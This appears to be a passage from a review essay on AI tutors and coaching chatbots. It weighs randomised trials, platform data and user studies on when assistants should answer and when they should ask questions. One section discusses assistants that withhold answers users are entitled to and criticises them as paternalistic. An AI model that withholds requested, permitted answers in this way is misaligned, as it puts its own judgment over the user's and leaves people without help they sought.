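The University of Maryland got a far more alarming result from its Virtual Study Assistant, a GPT-4o chatbot that answers questions using a course's own slides, documents and recordings. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes a trial in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, and randomly chose which of them would add the assistant.

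Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to the assistant. Participation on the course website, including discussion posts, assignments and quizzes, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, grades were an estimated 0.29 standard deviations lower, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

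The assistant mostly didn't coach, so this isn't strong evidence against coaching. Instructors could choose between a mode that answers directly and a tutor mode that guides students towards the answer. According to a passage from the working paper quoted in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026), direct answers were the default and only two instructors ended the term in tutor mode. In the same passage, Liu and colleagues caution that their findings don't establish the effects of tutoring with more scaffolding.

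Students also used the assistant mainly to get answers. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% involved practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

The trial isn't good evidence about answer engines either. Only about 15% of the students with access used the assistant even once, and some 40% of those had a single session. If the fall in grades came entirely from these users, and the same share of students used it in the sections being compared, each user would have lost

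0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations,

enough to take a middling student to the bottom 1% of the class. For participation, the same sum gives six standard deviations, which is absurd. Bartanen, an education professor, argues that with so little use one would expect to find no effect at all. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, a notice to its staff, adds that the results held even for students who had access and never used the assistant.

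Something other than chatting with the assistant must therefore explain most of the difference, possibly the instructors. An instructor who sets fewer online quizzes will record less participation, and a strict marker lowers the grades of a whole section. Random assignment evens out such differences only on average, and with 15 instructors on each side, a few unusual ones can affect the results a lot. Instructors who had the assistant may also have taught differently because of it.

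Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost, commissioned the trial and co-wrote the paper. She told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, "We don't have clear findings from the study", which seems a fair reading of the evidence. The university is holding off on a wider release.

### The answer engine in the other window

Like most pupils doing homework, Maryland's students could also use private chatbots. Surveys are a poor way to measure this use because pupils may not admit to it. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of chatbot use in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year.

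ALEKS doesn't record what students do in other windows, so the researchers compared changes in how quickly students solved word problems and graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem has no text to paste, because the student has to read a plot and move things around on the screen. Chatbot use should therefore have sped students up mainly on word problems, while a more general cause, such as better lessons, should have sped them up on both kinds.

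Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, time spent on word problems changed as follows, relative to graph problems:

| Level | Change in study time on word problems |
|---|---|
| Grade 5 | No detectable change |
| Middle school | 9.0% less |
| High school | 31.3% less |
| College | 26.9% less |

Students also sped up on word problems in placement tests, by 11.6%, when they took the tests without supervision, but not when they were supervised. Together with the rise by age, this is strong evidence that many students were using AI, although nobody observed them doing so.

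Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at what students remembered, using 6,698 answers from supervised tests to questions that the platform had assigned at random. The odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems (confidence interval 2% to 44%). A student who would previously have had a 60% chance of being right would now have about a 53% chance. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

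The researchers argue that only AI use can explain scores that fall under supervision and rise without it, but the two changes could have separate causes. Chatbot use during unsupervised tests would explain the rise, and a decline in reading skills could explain the fall, because word problems take more reading than graph problems do. Scores on the two kinds of problem followed similar trends before ChatGPT, which counts against the reading explanation, but those records begin only in mid-2020, during the pandemic.

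The study-time records and the memory results also come from separate datasets, so the researchers haven't shown that the students who rushed were the ones who forgot. And the platform can't distinguish a student who copied an answer from one who asked a chatbot for a hint and then worked quickly. It's plausible that AI use left students knowing less, and Bastani and colleagues' experiment with Turkish pupils makes it more so, but these records alone don't prove it.

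They do show that, outside a supervised classroom, a coaching assistant that adds a few minutes to each problem has to compete with a chatbot that seems to cut the work by a quarter or more, and students can switch at any time.

### Asking a coach for the answer

Some people keep using a coaching assistant but treat it as a source of answers. Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni saw this on a public website after a promising laboratory experiment (*Thinking Assistants*, 2023).

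In the experiment, 80 people considered whether professional success or work-life balance mattered more for their next five years. One group wrote their thoughts in an empty text box. The others talked to a chatbot that only asked questions, only gave advice, or did both. In a later revision of the paper, the chatbot used OpenAI's o1-mini, a model that is now outdated. Raters who didn't know which version each person had used found that people reflected more with the chatbot that did both. The experiment can't show that anyone decided better, because each group had only 20 people and the question has no right answer. The result fits the evidence from fact-checking that a question helps more when it comes with some information.

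Park and colleagues then built Gradschool.chat, which helps students and junior researchers choose a research direction, and collected 223 anonymous conversations. Users responded positively to about 65% of the assistant's replies, but most drifted back to asking for direct answers. Those who did were about half as engaged as those who went along with the assistant's questions, and they often found the exchange less helpful.

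Park and colleagues blame the habits people picked up from other chatbots. That's likely part of the reason, but people also come to such a site for different purposes. Somebody who only wants to know whether a program requires a master's degree needs one reply. Their short conversation would count as low engagement even if it fully answered their question.

In *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming*, Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel (2026) tried to change what 18 pupils in a Dutch programming class asked a chatbot for. The chatbot was told to act as a Socratic tutor and avoid direct solutions. In the first six weeks, pupils still copied assignment questions straight into the chat in about 19% of their messages. Pupils who asked for solutions in a larger share of their messages tended to have lower midterm grades, with a very strong correlation of −0.85. This doesn't show that asking lowered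 their grades, because struggling pupils have more reason to ask for solutions.

After the midterm, the class discussed the difference between asking for a solution and asking for just enough help to carry on. Each pupil then briefly reviewed their own messages with a researcher. Afterwards, pupils asked for a solution in a significantly smaller share of their messages (*p* = .036) and sent fewer messages overall. The average grade rose from 7.28 on the midterm to 7.56 on the final exam, but the increase was not statistically significant (*p* = .083).

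Even a significant rise in grades would have been hard to interpret, because the final was a different exam from the midterm and may have been easier. A class of 19 at another school used the chatbot without this guidance, but it took no midterm, so we can't tell how much grades would have changed without the guidance. Valle Torre and colleagues suggest that better questions can't make up for gaps in a pupil's basic knowledge. It's also possible that the guidance helped a little, but that 18 pupils were too few to detect the effect. Amanlou and colleagues reported much larger gains after similar training in Tehran, but their groups weren't properly comparable.

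Some students seem to adjust how they use AI without any training. Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati, in *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning*, followed 68 undergraduates who were learning to critique research papers and could use any chatbot for homework. Those who used one scored lower on the first of three unassisted exams, but the gap narrowed over the term. The researchers think many students saw the effect on their exam results and changed how they used AI. If so, some of the coaching came from the exams. A person who checks health claims at home gets no such feedback and may never find out that they were wrong.

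### What engagement can mean

Researchers and companies use "engagement" to mean time spent in a chat, voluntary return or productive effort, and one can rise while another falls. In the Dutch class, pupils sent fewer messages after the guidance but used more of them to seek understanding. In the copilot experiment by Bink and colleagues, people spent three minutes chatting about how to check sources and then opened fewer of them.

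The same product can look like a success or a failure depending on how its use is measured. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a year-long study of Goblins, a mathematics site where teachers assign problems and an AI tutor helps pupils by text, drawing or voice. Half of the 6,000 middle-school pupils solved at least two problems a week, which is unusually good for school software, but only 6% used the site for at least half an hour a week, which is ordinary. Pupils who solved two or more problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who did less, but they may simply have been more motivated.

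More use doesn't guarantee more learning. *Access is Not Enough* reports two randomised trials of an AI reading platform in elementary schools. Nearly half of the pupils who worked on their own never used it, despite having time set aside, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Pupils who had an adult beside them to keep them engaged used the platform more, but their achievement didn't rise, according to Oreopoulos and Low.

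In Tennessee, pupils who were still in the remedial classes practised for 42 minutes a week in autumn 2025 and 48 minutes the following spring, while their conversations with Khanmigo stayed at about 2.6 a week. A company tracking conversations per minute of practice would see a decline, even though the pupils were doing more mathematics.

With a coaching assistant, a fall in voluntary return may be a good sign. Suppose one user spends ten minutes asking a coach for a verdict on traction, gives up, and comes back the next week to do the same with melatonin. Another asks a single question, spends eight minutes reading the Cochrane review, and checks the melatonin claim without the assistant. The second user has learned what the assistant was meant to teach, but has fewer minutes and messages in the chat log and no return visit, and so appears to have abandoned it.

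Oreopoulos and Low's count of messages after mistakes is a closer measure of productive effort than minutes, because it covers moments when a pupil needs help. But it doesn't distinguish a pupil who fixes a mistake alone from one who moves on without fixing it. To tell them apart, researchers would have to record what each pupil did next, including whether they tried again and got it right.

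## Why users push back, and what designers can change

After their experiment on checking medical claims, Bink and colleagues asked users what they liked and disliked about the copilot and what a perfect one would do. Many disliked its questions. One person wrote that it "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results". Another wanted it to answer "as effectively as Google would", the way ChatGPT does. Participants were blunter in the chats themselves. One told the copilot, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you", and another typed, "I really don't know what you want me to say".

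Other people liked the questions. "It made me think rather than just searching without thinking", one wrote, and another said, "It asked me, rather than told me, so it felt like active learning". People also wanted different things from the copilot. Some wanted it to do all the research and report back, which would make it an answer engine. One wanted it to be part teacher and part mentor, and to remember their long-term aims.

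These comments show the range of reactions but not how common each one was, because Bink and colleagues don't count the complaints. They also asked everyone to name something they disliked, so even contented users had a reason to think of a complaint. The people who left after one message, when they learned that the copilot wouldn't give them the answer, showed resistance more clearly because nobody had prompted them to object.

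### What people are objecting to

Some of the frustration comes from what people expect a chatbot to do. The copilot introduced itself as a guide to judging sources, but most people treated it as an answer engine. One asked it to limit its sources, apparently believing that it was searching in the background. *A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning* (2026) describes similar frustration with CoSMoAgent, which asks students questions while they build computer models in science lessons. Educators blamed ChatGPT for getting students used to immediate answers. The frustration was partly useful in that classroom, because students who gave up on getting answers often worked the problem out with their partners, but somebody checking a claim at home has no partner to work with.

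A study of health coaching fits the educators' explanation that people prefer what they are used to, but adds little support for it. In *Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 31 people talked to five chatbots about a problem of their own choosing, such as poor sleep, and ranked them. One chatbot was directive: it readily gave advice, as most chatbots do. Seven of the 24 people with at least moderate chatbot experience (29.2%) ranked it first, and none of the seven less experienced people did. If experience made no difference, a split that uneven would still turn up about 13% of the time.

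Another common complaint is the time coaching takes. Sabouri and colleagues found that people checking short claims wanted advice to be "short and sweet". *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* reports that students under severe time pressure resisted sequences of questions they couldn't skip. The tool's designers therefore switched to a layered interface that gives a quick orientation before any slow reasoning.

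Yet people will sometimes accept a much longer session. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, taught 400 American adults to write equations for problems such as fencing a yard with a gate. After each attempt, some people saw only the correct answer, some also read a general explanation, and some got an AI's explanation of their own mistake as well. The rest talked to an AI tutor that withheld the answer and asked questions to guide them to it. The tutored sessions took nearly twice as long, but people found them less burdensome, less frustrating and more interesting. Asher and colleagues had predicted that people would find them more burdensome.

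Several things could explain why these people put up with questions that annoyed the copilot's users. They knew they were there to learn and that a test would follow. The researchers had also turned away the 470 applicants who could already solve this kind of problem. And the questions helped, since people corrected 64% of their errors during the dialogue. The experiment can't show which of these mattered most, but it is evidence against the idea that people simply resent the time the questions take.

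A question that the user can't answer wastes the user's time. "If i knew that i wouldnt need you" is a complaint about such questions. In Sabouri and colleagues' experiment, one advice style gave evidence and then competing interpretations of it. For the claim that Ty Cobb was born in Atlanta, the questions were whether Narrows was part of Atlanta and whether Cobb could have been born in the country of Georgia. One participant found the questions so frustrating that they stopped reading them and relied on the first statement.

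In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) examined asking questions separately from withholding solutions, two practices that most studies combine. They randomly assigned students in an introductory programming course to one of four assistants and analysed data from 132 students. None of the assistants would write a complete solution. Two gave brief, direct explanations, and two only asked questions. One of each kind had access to the problem and the student's code.

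| Assistant | Students | "Helped me complete the tasks" (1 to 5) | Messages per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains, sees the code | 37 | 4.27 | 4.1 |
| Explains, doesn't see the code | 32 | 4.16 | 4.7 |
| Only asks questions, sees the code | 30 | 3.53 | 5.1 |
| Only asks questions, doesn't see the code | 33 | 4.12 | 11.1 |

Students rated both explaining assistants well, although neither would give them the solution. That suggests people will tolerate an assistant that withholds the answer if it gives them something else useful. One student complained that a questioning assistant used "circle reasoning", meaning it answered questions with more questions.

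Oddly, the questioning assistant got its worst rating when it could see the code. Students may resent questions more from an assistant that can see what's wrong, but Eastwood and colleagues didn't test this. Nearly everyone (128 of 132) finished all three tasks, so the low rating reflects how the help felt more than whether students succeeded. Seven of the 30 students (23%) whose questioning assistant could see the code also used another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The analysis left out students who never used the assigned chatbot, so some of the strongest objectors may be missing.

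Skilled users complain instead that they don't need the lesson. "I back myself to spot what is good and what isn't", one person told the copilot. Kalyuga's work on expertise would predict this. But people aren't always good judges of whether they need help. *HelpCoach* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 44 students using a chatbot in a web-programming course. Some saw no point in prompts to improve their questions because they already considered themselves self-directed. Across the class, though, students' ratings of how specific their questions were did not correlate significantly with the questions' actual specificity.

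Finally, people want a say in how they get help. One copilot user asked for an option to get answers, and another wanted a copilot that "sits in the background that you can call on". A student in Eastwood and colleagues' study called the questioning assistant "super rigid". Even users who are happy to learn can have this complaint, because they may want an example at one time and a hint at another.

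Still, people don't always want the answer. In a survey of 330 students, *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) found that 65.6% wanted hints when they were stuck, so that they could carry on thinking. In their written answers, 54.9% said that an AI tutor should never give the answer directly. Students ask for slightly different help during a task. Those in Jin and colleagues' class sometimes asked the chatbot for a hint, but none asked it to pose questions that would make them think.

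### Liking an assistant and benefiting from it

If people always liked what helped them, designers could build whatever got the best ratings. Several experiments suggest that they can't.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied cognitive forcing, or designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its advice. They analysed data from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs made people click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

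| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions (1 to 5) | | 3.91 | 3.72 |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people still did better without AI on the questions where the AI was wrong. Forcing did not change average accuracy across all questions.

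Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Average ratings of liking and trust fit that conclusion, but neither differed significantly between the two kinds of AI design. The conclusion rests mainly on correlations between better performance and lower trust and preference when the AI was wrong. Something other than the design could explain part of this, because people who notice an AI's mistakes will both avoid them and trust it less.

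People who said they enjoy effortful thinking rated the forcing designs significantly lower than immediate suggestions (3.44 compared with 3.75). People who enjoy it less rated the forcing designs slightly higher than immediate suggestions, though that difference could be due to chance. Pushback therefore doesn't always come from laziness, since someone who likes to think may see no need for a tool that makes them do it. Buçinca and colleagues also report that the benefits went mostly to people who enjoy thinking, but that depends on the measure. In finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, the two groups improved by 21 and 17 points.

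A classroom experiment found a clearer difference between how much students learned and how much they felt they had learned. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, studied 149 students in introductory physics at Harvard. In one class, half of the students listened to a polished lecture on static equilibrium while the others tried the same problems in small groups before seeing the solutions. In the next class, on fluids, the groups swapped. Everyone got the same handouts and full solutions.

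Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a test after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. Deslauriers and colleagues think students took the effort of active learning as a sign that they were learning badly and the smoothness of the lecture as a sign that they were learning well. A user who struggles with a coach and then reads a fluent paragraph from an answer engine could easily make the same mistake. But the active class ended with the solution, so the result supports delaying an answer more than never giving one. The study also covered only two class meetings, with tests straight afterwards.

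The split doesn't always appear. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* describes a similar experiment in which medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions. These students already had degrees, which may have made them better judges of their own learning. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey in which 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. How the instructor ran the class accounted for some of the bad impression, though the survey can't establish cause.

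In Sabouri and colleagues' experiment, people liked advice best when it surrounded the key fact with extra context, but this style's improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant. For the claim that nitrogen was discovered in 1772, the advice described how Daniel Rutherford called the gas "noxious air" that year and why. One person said this style supplied facts and context quickly. Direct information, one of the styles that clearly improved accuracy, ranked in the middle for preference.

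Sabouri and colleagues also write that people especially disliked styles that asked questions. Participants' comments support this, but their rankings only partly do. The style with competing interpretations ranked near the bottom, while Socratic questions were statistically indistinguishable from direct information. Participants agreed only weakly about the order (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1), so no single style would have pleased most of them.

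The health-coaching study suggests that people don't always just want to be told what to do. Of the 31 users, 67.7% ranked one of the two facilitative chatbots first. These chatbots explored the person's situation and encouraged them to find their own way forward, but also made recommendations. The two interrogative chatbots asked many questions before making any recommendation, and users cut off 58% and 71% of those conversations, compared with 16% to 19% for the facilitative chatbots and 26% for the directive one.

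The facilitative chatbots had an advantage over the copilot because they asked questions users could answer. People know when they go to bed and what they have already tried, and sleep advice is better when it takes this into account. When the copilot asks someone how they would judge a study of traction, it is asking for knowledge they don't have. Health coaching also has no single correct answer, so the study can show which chatbot people liked but not which one helped them more.

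### When the user is right to want the answer

Some users only want an answer. A parent with a feverish child wants to know whether two medicines are safe to give together, a physiotherapist wants to confirm what the latest review says about traction, and someone settling a bet about jet lag has no interest in learning to read a clinical trial. An assistant that could answer these people but asks them questions instead is paternalistic, and good intentions don't excuse putting its designer's idea of what is good for them ahead of their own.

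People rely on other people's knowledge all the time, and they are usually right to. A pharmacist who answered the parent's question with "How might you find out?" would be doing the job badly, even if the parent learned some pharmacology as a result. Withholding an answer can also leave people with a wrong belief, as it did for many of the copilot's users. Users lose the most when the assistant is reliable, because they give up a correct answer for a lesson they didn't ask for.

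The studies of liking and learning don't refute this objection. Deslauriers and colleagues showed that students can misjudge how much they have learned, but the person settling the bet probably knows whether they want to learn.

Defenders of coaching can reply that many people want both the skill and the quick answer, and choose the quick answer in the moment. One user of Jin and colleagues' system valued its help in "fighting our urges to still learn". If someone learning Spanish asks a friend to refuse to speak English with them, it would be strange to call the friend paternalistic for still refusing when the learner gets tired. The surveyed students who said that a tutor should never give the answer were asking for something similar. People may also not notice when quick answers harm their learning. The Turkish pupils who had an open chat during practice didn't realise that they had done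 worse in the exam.

This reply is strong when the user has chosen to be taught, and fairly strong for children at school. It doesn't apply to the parent, who hasn't chosen to be taught. A student who agrees to coaching in algebra also hasn't agreed to coaching on medicines.

An assistant that is sometimes wrong should give sources with its answers and say honestly how sure it is, so that users can decide how much to check. Defenders of coaching can also point out that users need to be able to check the assistant, but refusing to answer withholds correct answers along with wrong ones.

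Designers also have to decide how an assistant responds without knowing who is asking. A message about a deadline may come from a physiotherapist with a patient waiting or from a pupil avoiding homework. A pupil who is wrongly given the answer loses some practice, but a physiotherapist who is wrongly coached instead loses time and may make a worse decision. For a public assistant, this favours answering by default and offering to coach, which is close to what OpenAI's published rules recommend. A school can reasonably choose to coach by default.

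### What designers can change

An assistant can announce at the start that it coaches. This is honest and easy, but it doesn't seem to achieve much alone, since the copilot did it and most people still asked for the answer. The educators who used CoSMoAgent wanted teachers to explain beforehand why it withholds answers. Deslauriers and McCarty, in *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, advise teachers to tell students that struggle is a sign of deep learning. That advice needs care with an AI coach, because people also struggle when they're stuck on a question they can't answer, and in Sabouri and colleagues' experiment such people learned little from the struggle. Sabouri and colleagues propose telling users about the style and offering Socratic questions as a "reflection mode" that they can turn on. They haven't tested this, and they note that disclosure might change how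 well the questions work. None of these proposals comes with an experiment in which only some of an AI coach's users heard the explanation.

Asking people what they want is more promising, but asking once may not be enough. Zhang, He and Santos (2026), in *Tackling the Scaffolding Paradox*, built a robot that gives practice job interviews and tried it with eight anxious students over three weekly sessions. In the second week, students chose at the start between feedback after every answer and feedback at the end. Immediate feedback was clear but interrupted the conversation and overloaded them, while delayed feedback felt realistic but was too vague to act on. In the third week, they could accept or decline feedback during the interview, and they reported more trust and less overload. Everyone tried the versions in the same order and no group went without the robot, so growing familiarity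 could explain some of the improvement. Asking users whether they want an answer or a lesson about an online claim is still an untested proposal.

Some of the copilot's users wanted an option to reveal the answer. The closest test of this is an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which one design hid the AI's suggestion until the person clicked a button. This was one of three forcing designs, which as a group reduced over-reliance and didn't differ significantly from one another, so a button may preserve some independent thought. But the experiment measured decisions made with the AI's help and had no later test without it. People may also click at once, much as the Turkish pupils used their open chat, which would harm learning. A designer could make the button appear only after the user has attempted an answer.

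Requiring an attempt has the best evidence of these changes, at least for people who have come to learn. In Asher and colleagues' experiment, everyone tried each problem first, so the results show what a coach should do after an attempt. People who then worked with the Socratic tutor scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on questions like the ones they had practised than people who read explanations. The explanations, even the personal ones, didn't reliably beat showing the correct answer. An attempt followed by the right answer is therefore a reasonable, simple design, and a dialogue about the mistake can improve on it. However, writing an equation takes only a minute, and people can see when they've got it right. A first guess about traction is much less informative, since anyone can say "no" without thinking.

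Adapting to the user's skill should reduce complaints that coaching is redundant. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* compared two fixed tutors with one that increases or withdraws help according to what the learner does. Learners found the adaptive tutor less frustrating than the fixed tutor that withheld help, but more frustrating than the one that answered on request. Asked to name the most frustrating tutor, 40 learners named the adaptive one and 40 the withholding one, so the improvement over withholding is uncertain. Learners also often replied to the adaptive tutor's questions with "it's fine" or asked it to do the work, and a rule that withdraws help after a correct answer can't use such replies. Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter designs for people who enjoy thinking less, because those people didn't seem to mind them. This is also only a proposal, and an uncomfortable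 one, because it would give people less choice if they are unlikely to complain.

Bink and colleagues recommend moving the help into the search page, for example by highlighting what to look for in a result. One of their participants wanted to see a trust level when hovering over a link. Help within the page would let people practise on the results in front of them instead of describing to a chatbot how they would search, but Bink and colleagues haven't tested it. Eastwood and colleagues' results suggest that seeing the user's work isn't enough. Students liked the questioning assistant least when it had the full context, so an assistant that can see a search result should probably also say something useful about it.

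The most developed way to give users control is HelpCoach, Jin and colleagues' add-on for chatbots. It rates each question from one to three stars, based on whether the question specifies both a topic and a kind of help. If the question is too vague, the student picks a topic and one of six kinds of help: the answer or next steps, an explanation, a check of their work, a hint, a similar example, or questions to make them think. Students can still get an answer, but they have to decide whether they want one.

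An earlier version of HelpCoach showed prompts on every second message, whether or not the student needed them. Jin and colleagues learned from this, and HelpCoach now prompts students only when a question is vague and lets them skip the prompt. In a trial with 40 students learning web programming, half used a chatbot with HelpCoach and half used the same chatbot without it. Both groups had some training in how to ask for help.

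| | HelpCoach | Chatbot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Specific questions in the second task, before any prompting | 65.4% | 33.9% |
| Gain on a six-question test, same day | 1.9 | 1.2 (difference could be chance) |
| Gain on the same test a week later | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Specific questions a week later, without HelpCoach | 43.7% | 32.1% (difference could be chance) |

Students generally didn't find HelpCoach distracting, and they skipped it for only 8% of their questions. But one student sometimes just wanted "a quick syntax question answered", and another thought HelpCoach was "rather useless" for people who already know the field.

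The result a week later is encouraging but uncertain. Only 30 of the 40 students came back, 17 from the HelpCoach group and 13 from the other. The students answered the same six questions three times, and the HelpCoach group had started half a point lower, which left it more room to improve.

It's also unclear why HelpCoach would have worked. Its users asked more specific questions, but the chatbot's help was no more targeted than what it gave the other group, and it sometimes included the full answer when a student had asked for a hint. If the benefit is real, it may have come from students working out what to ask. That would be useful to designers, because people seem to mind this kind of effort much less than a string of questions from the assistant.

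A menu for online claims could let users choose a verdict with sources, a pointer to the best review, a demonstration on a similar claim, or questions to work through. Nobody has tested such a menu for claims, and Althea, which also let users choose their help, produced no measurable benefit on new claims.
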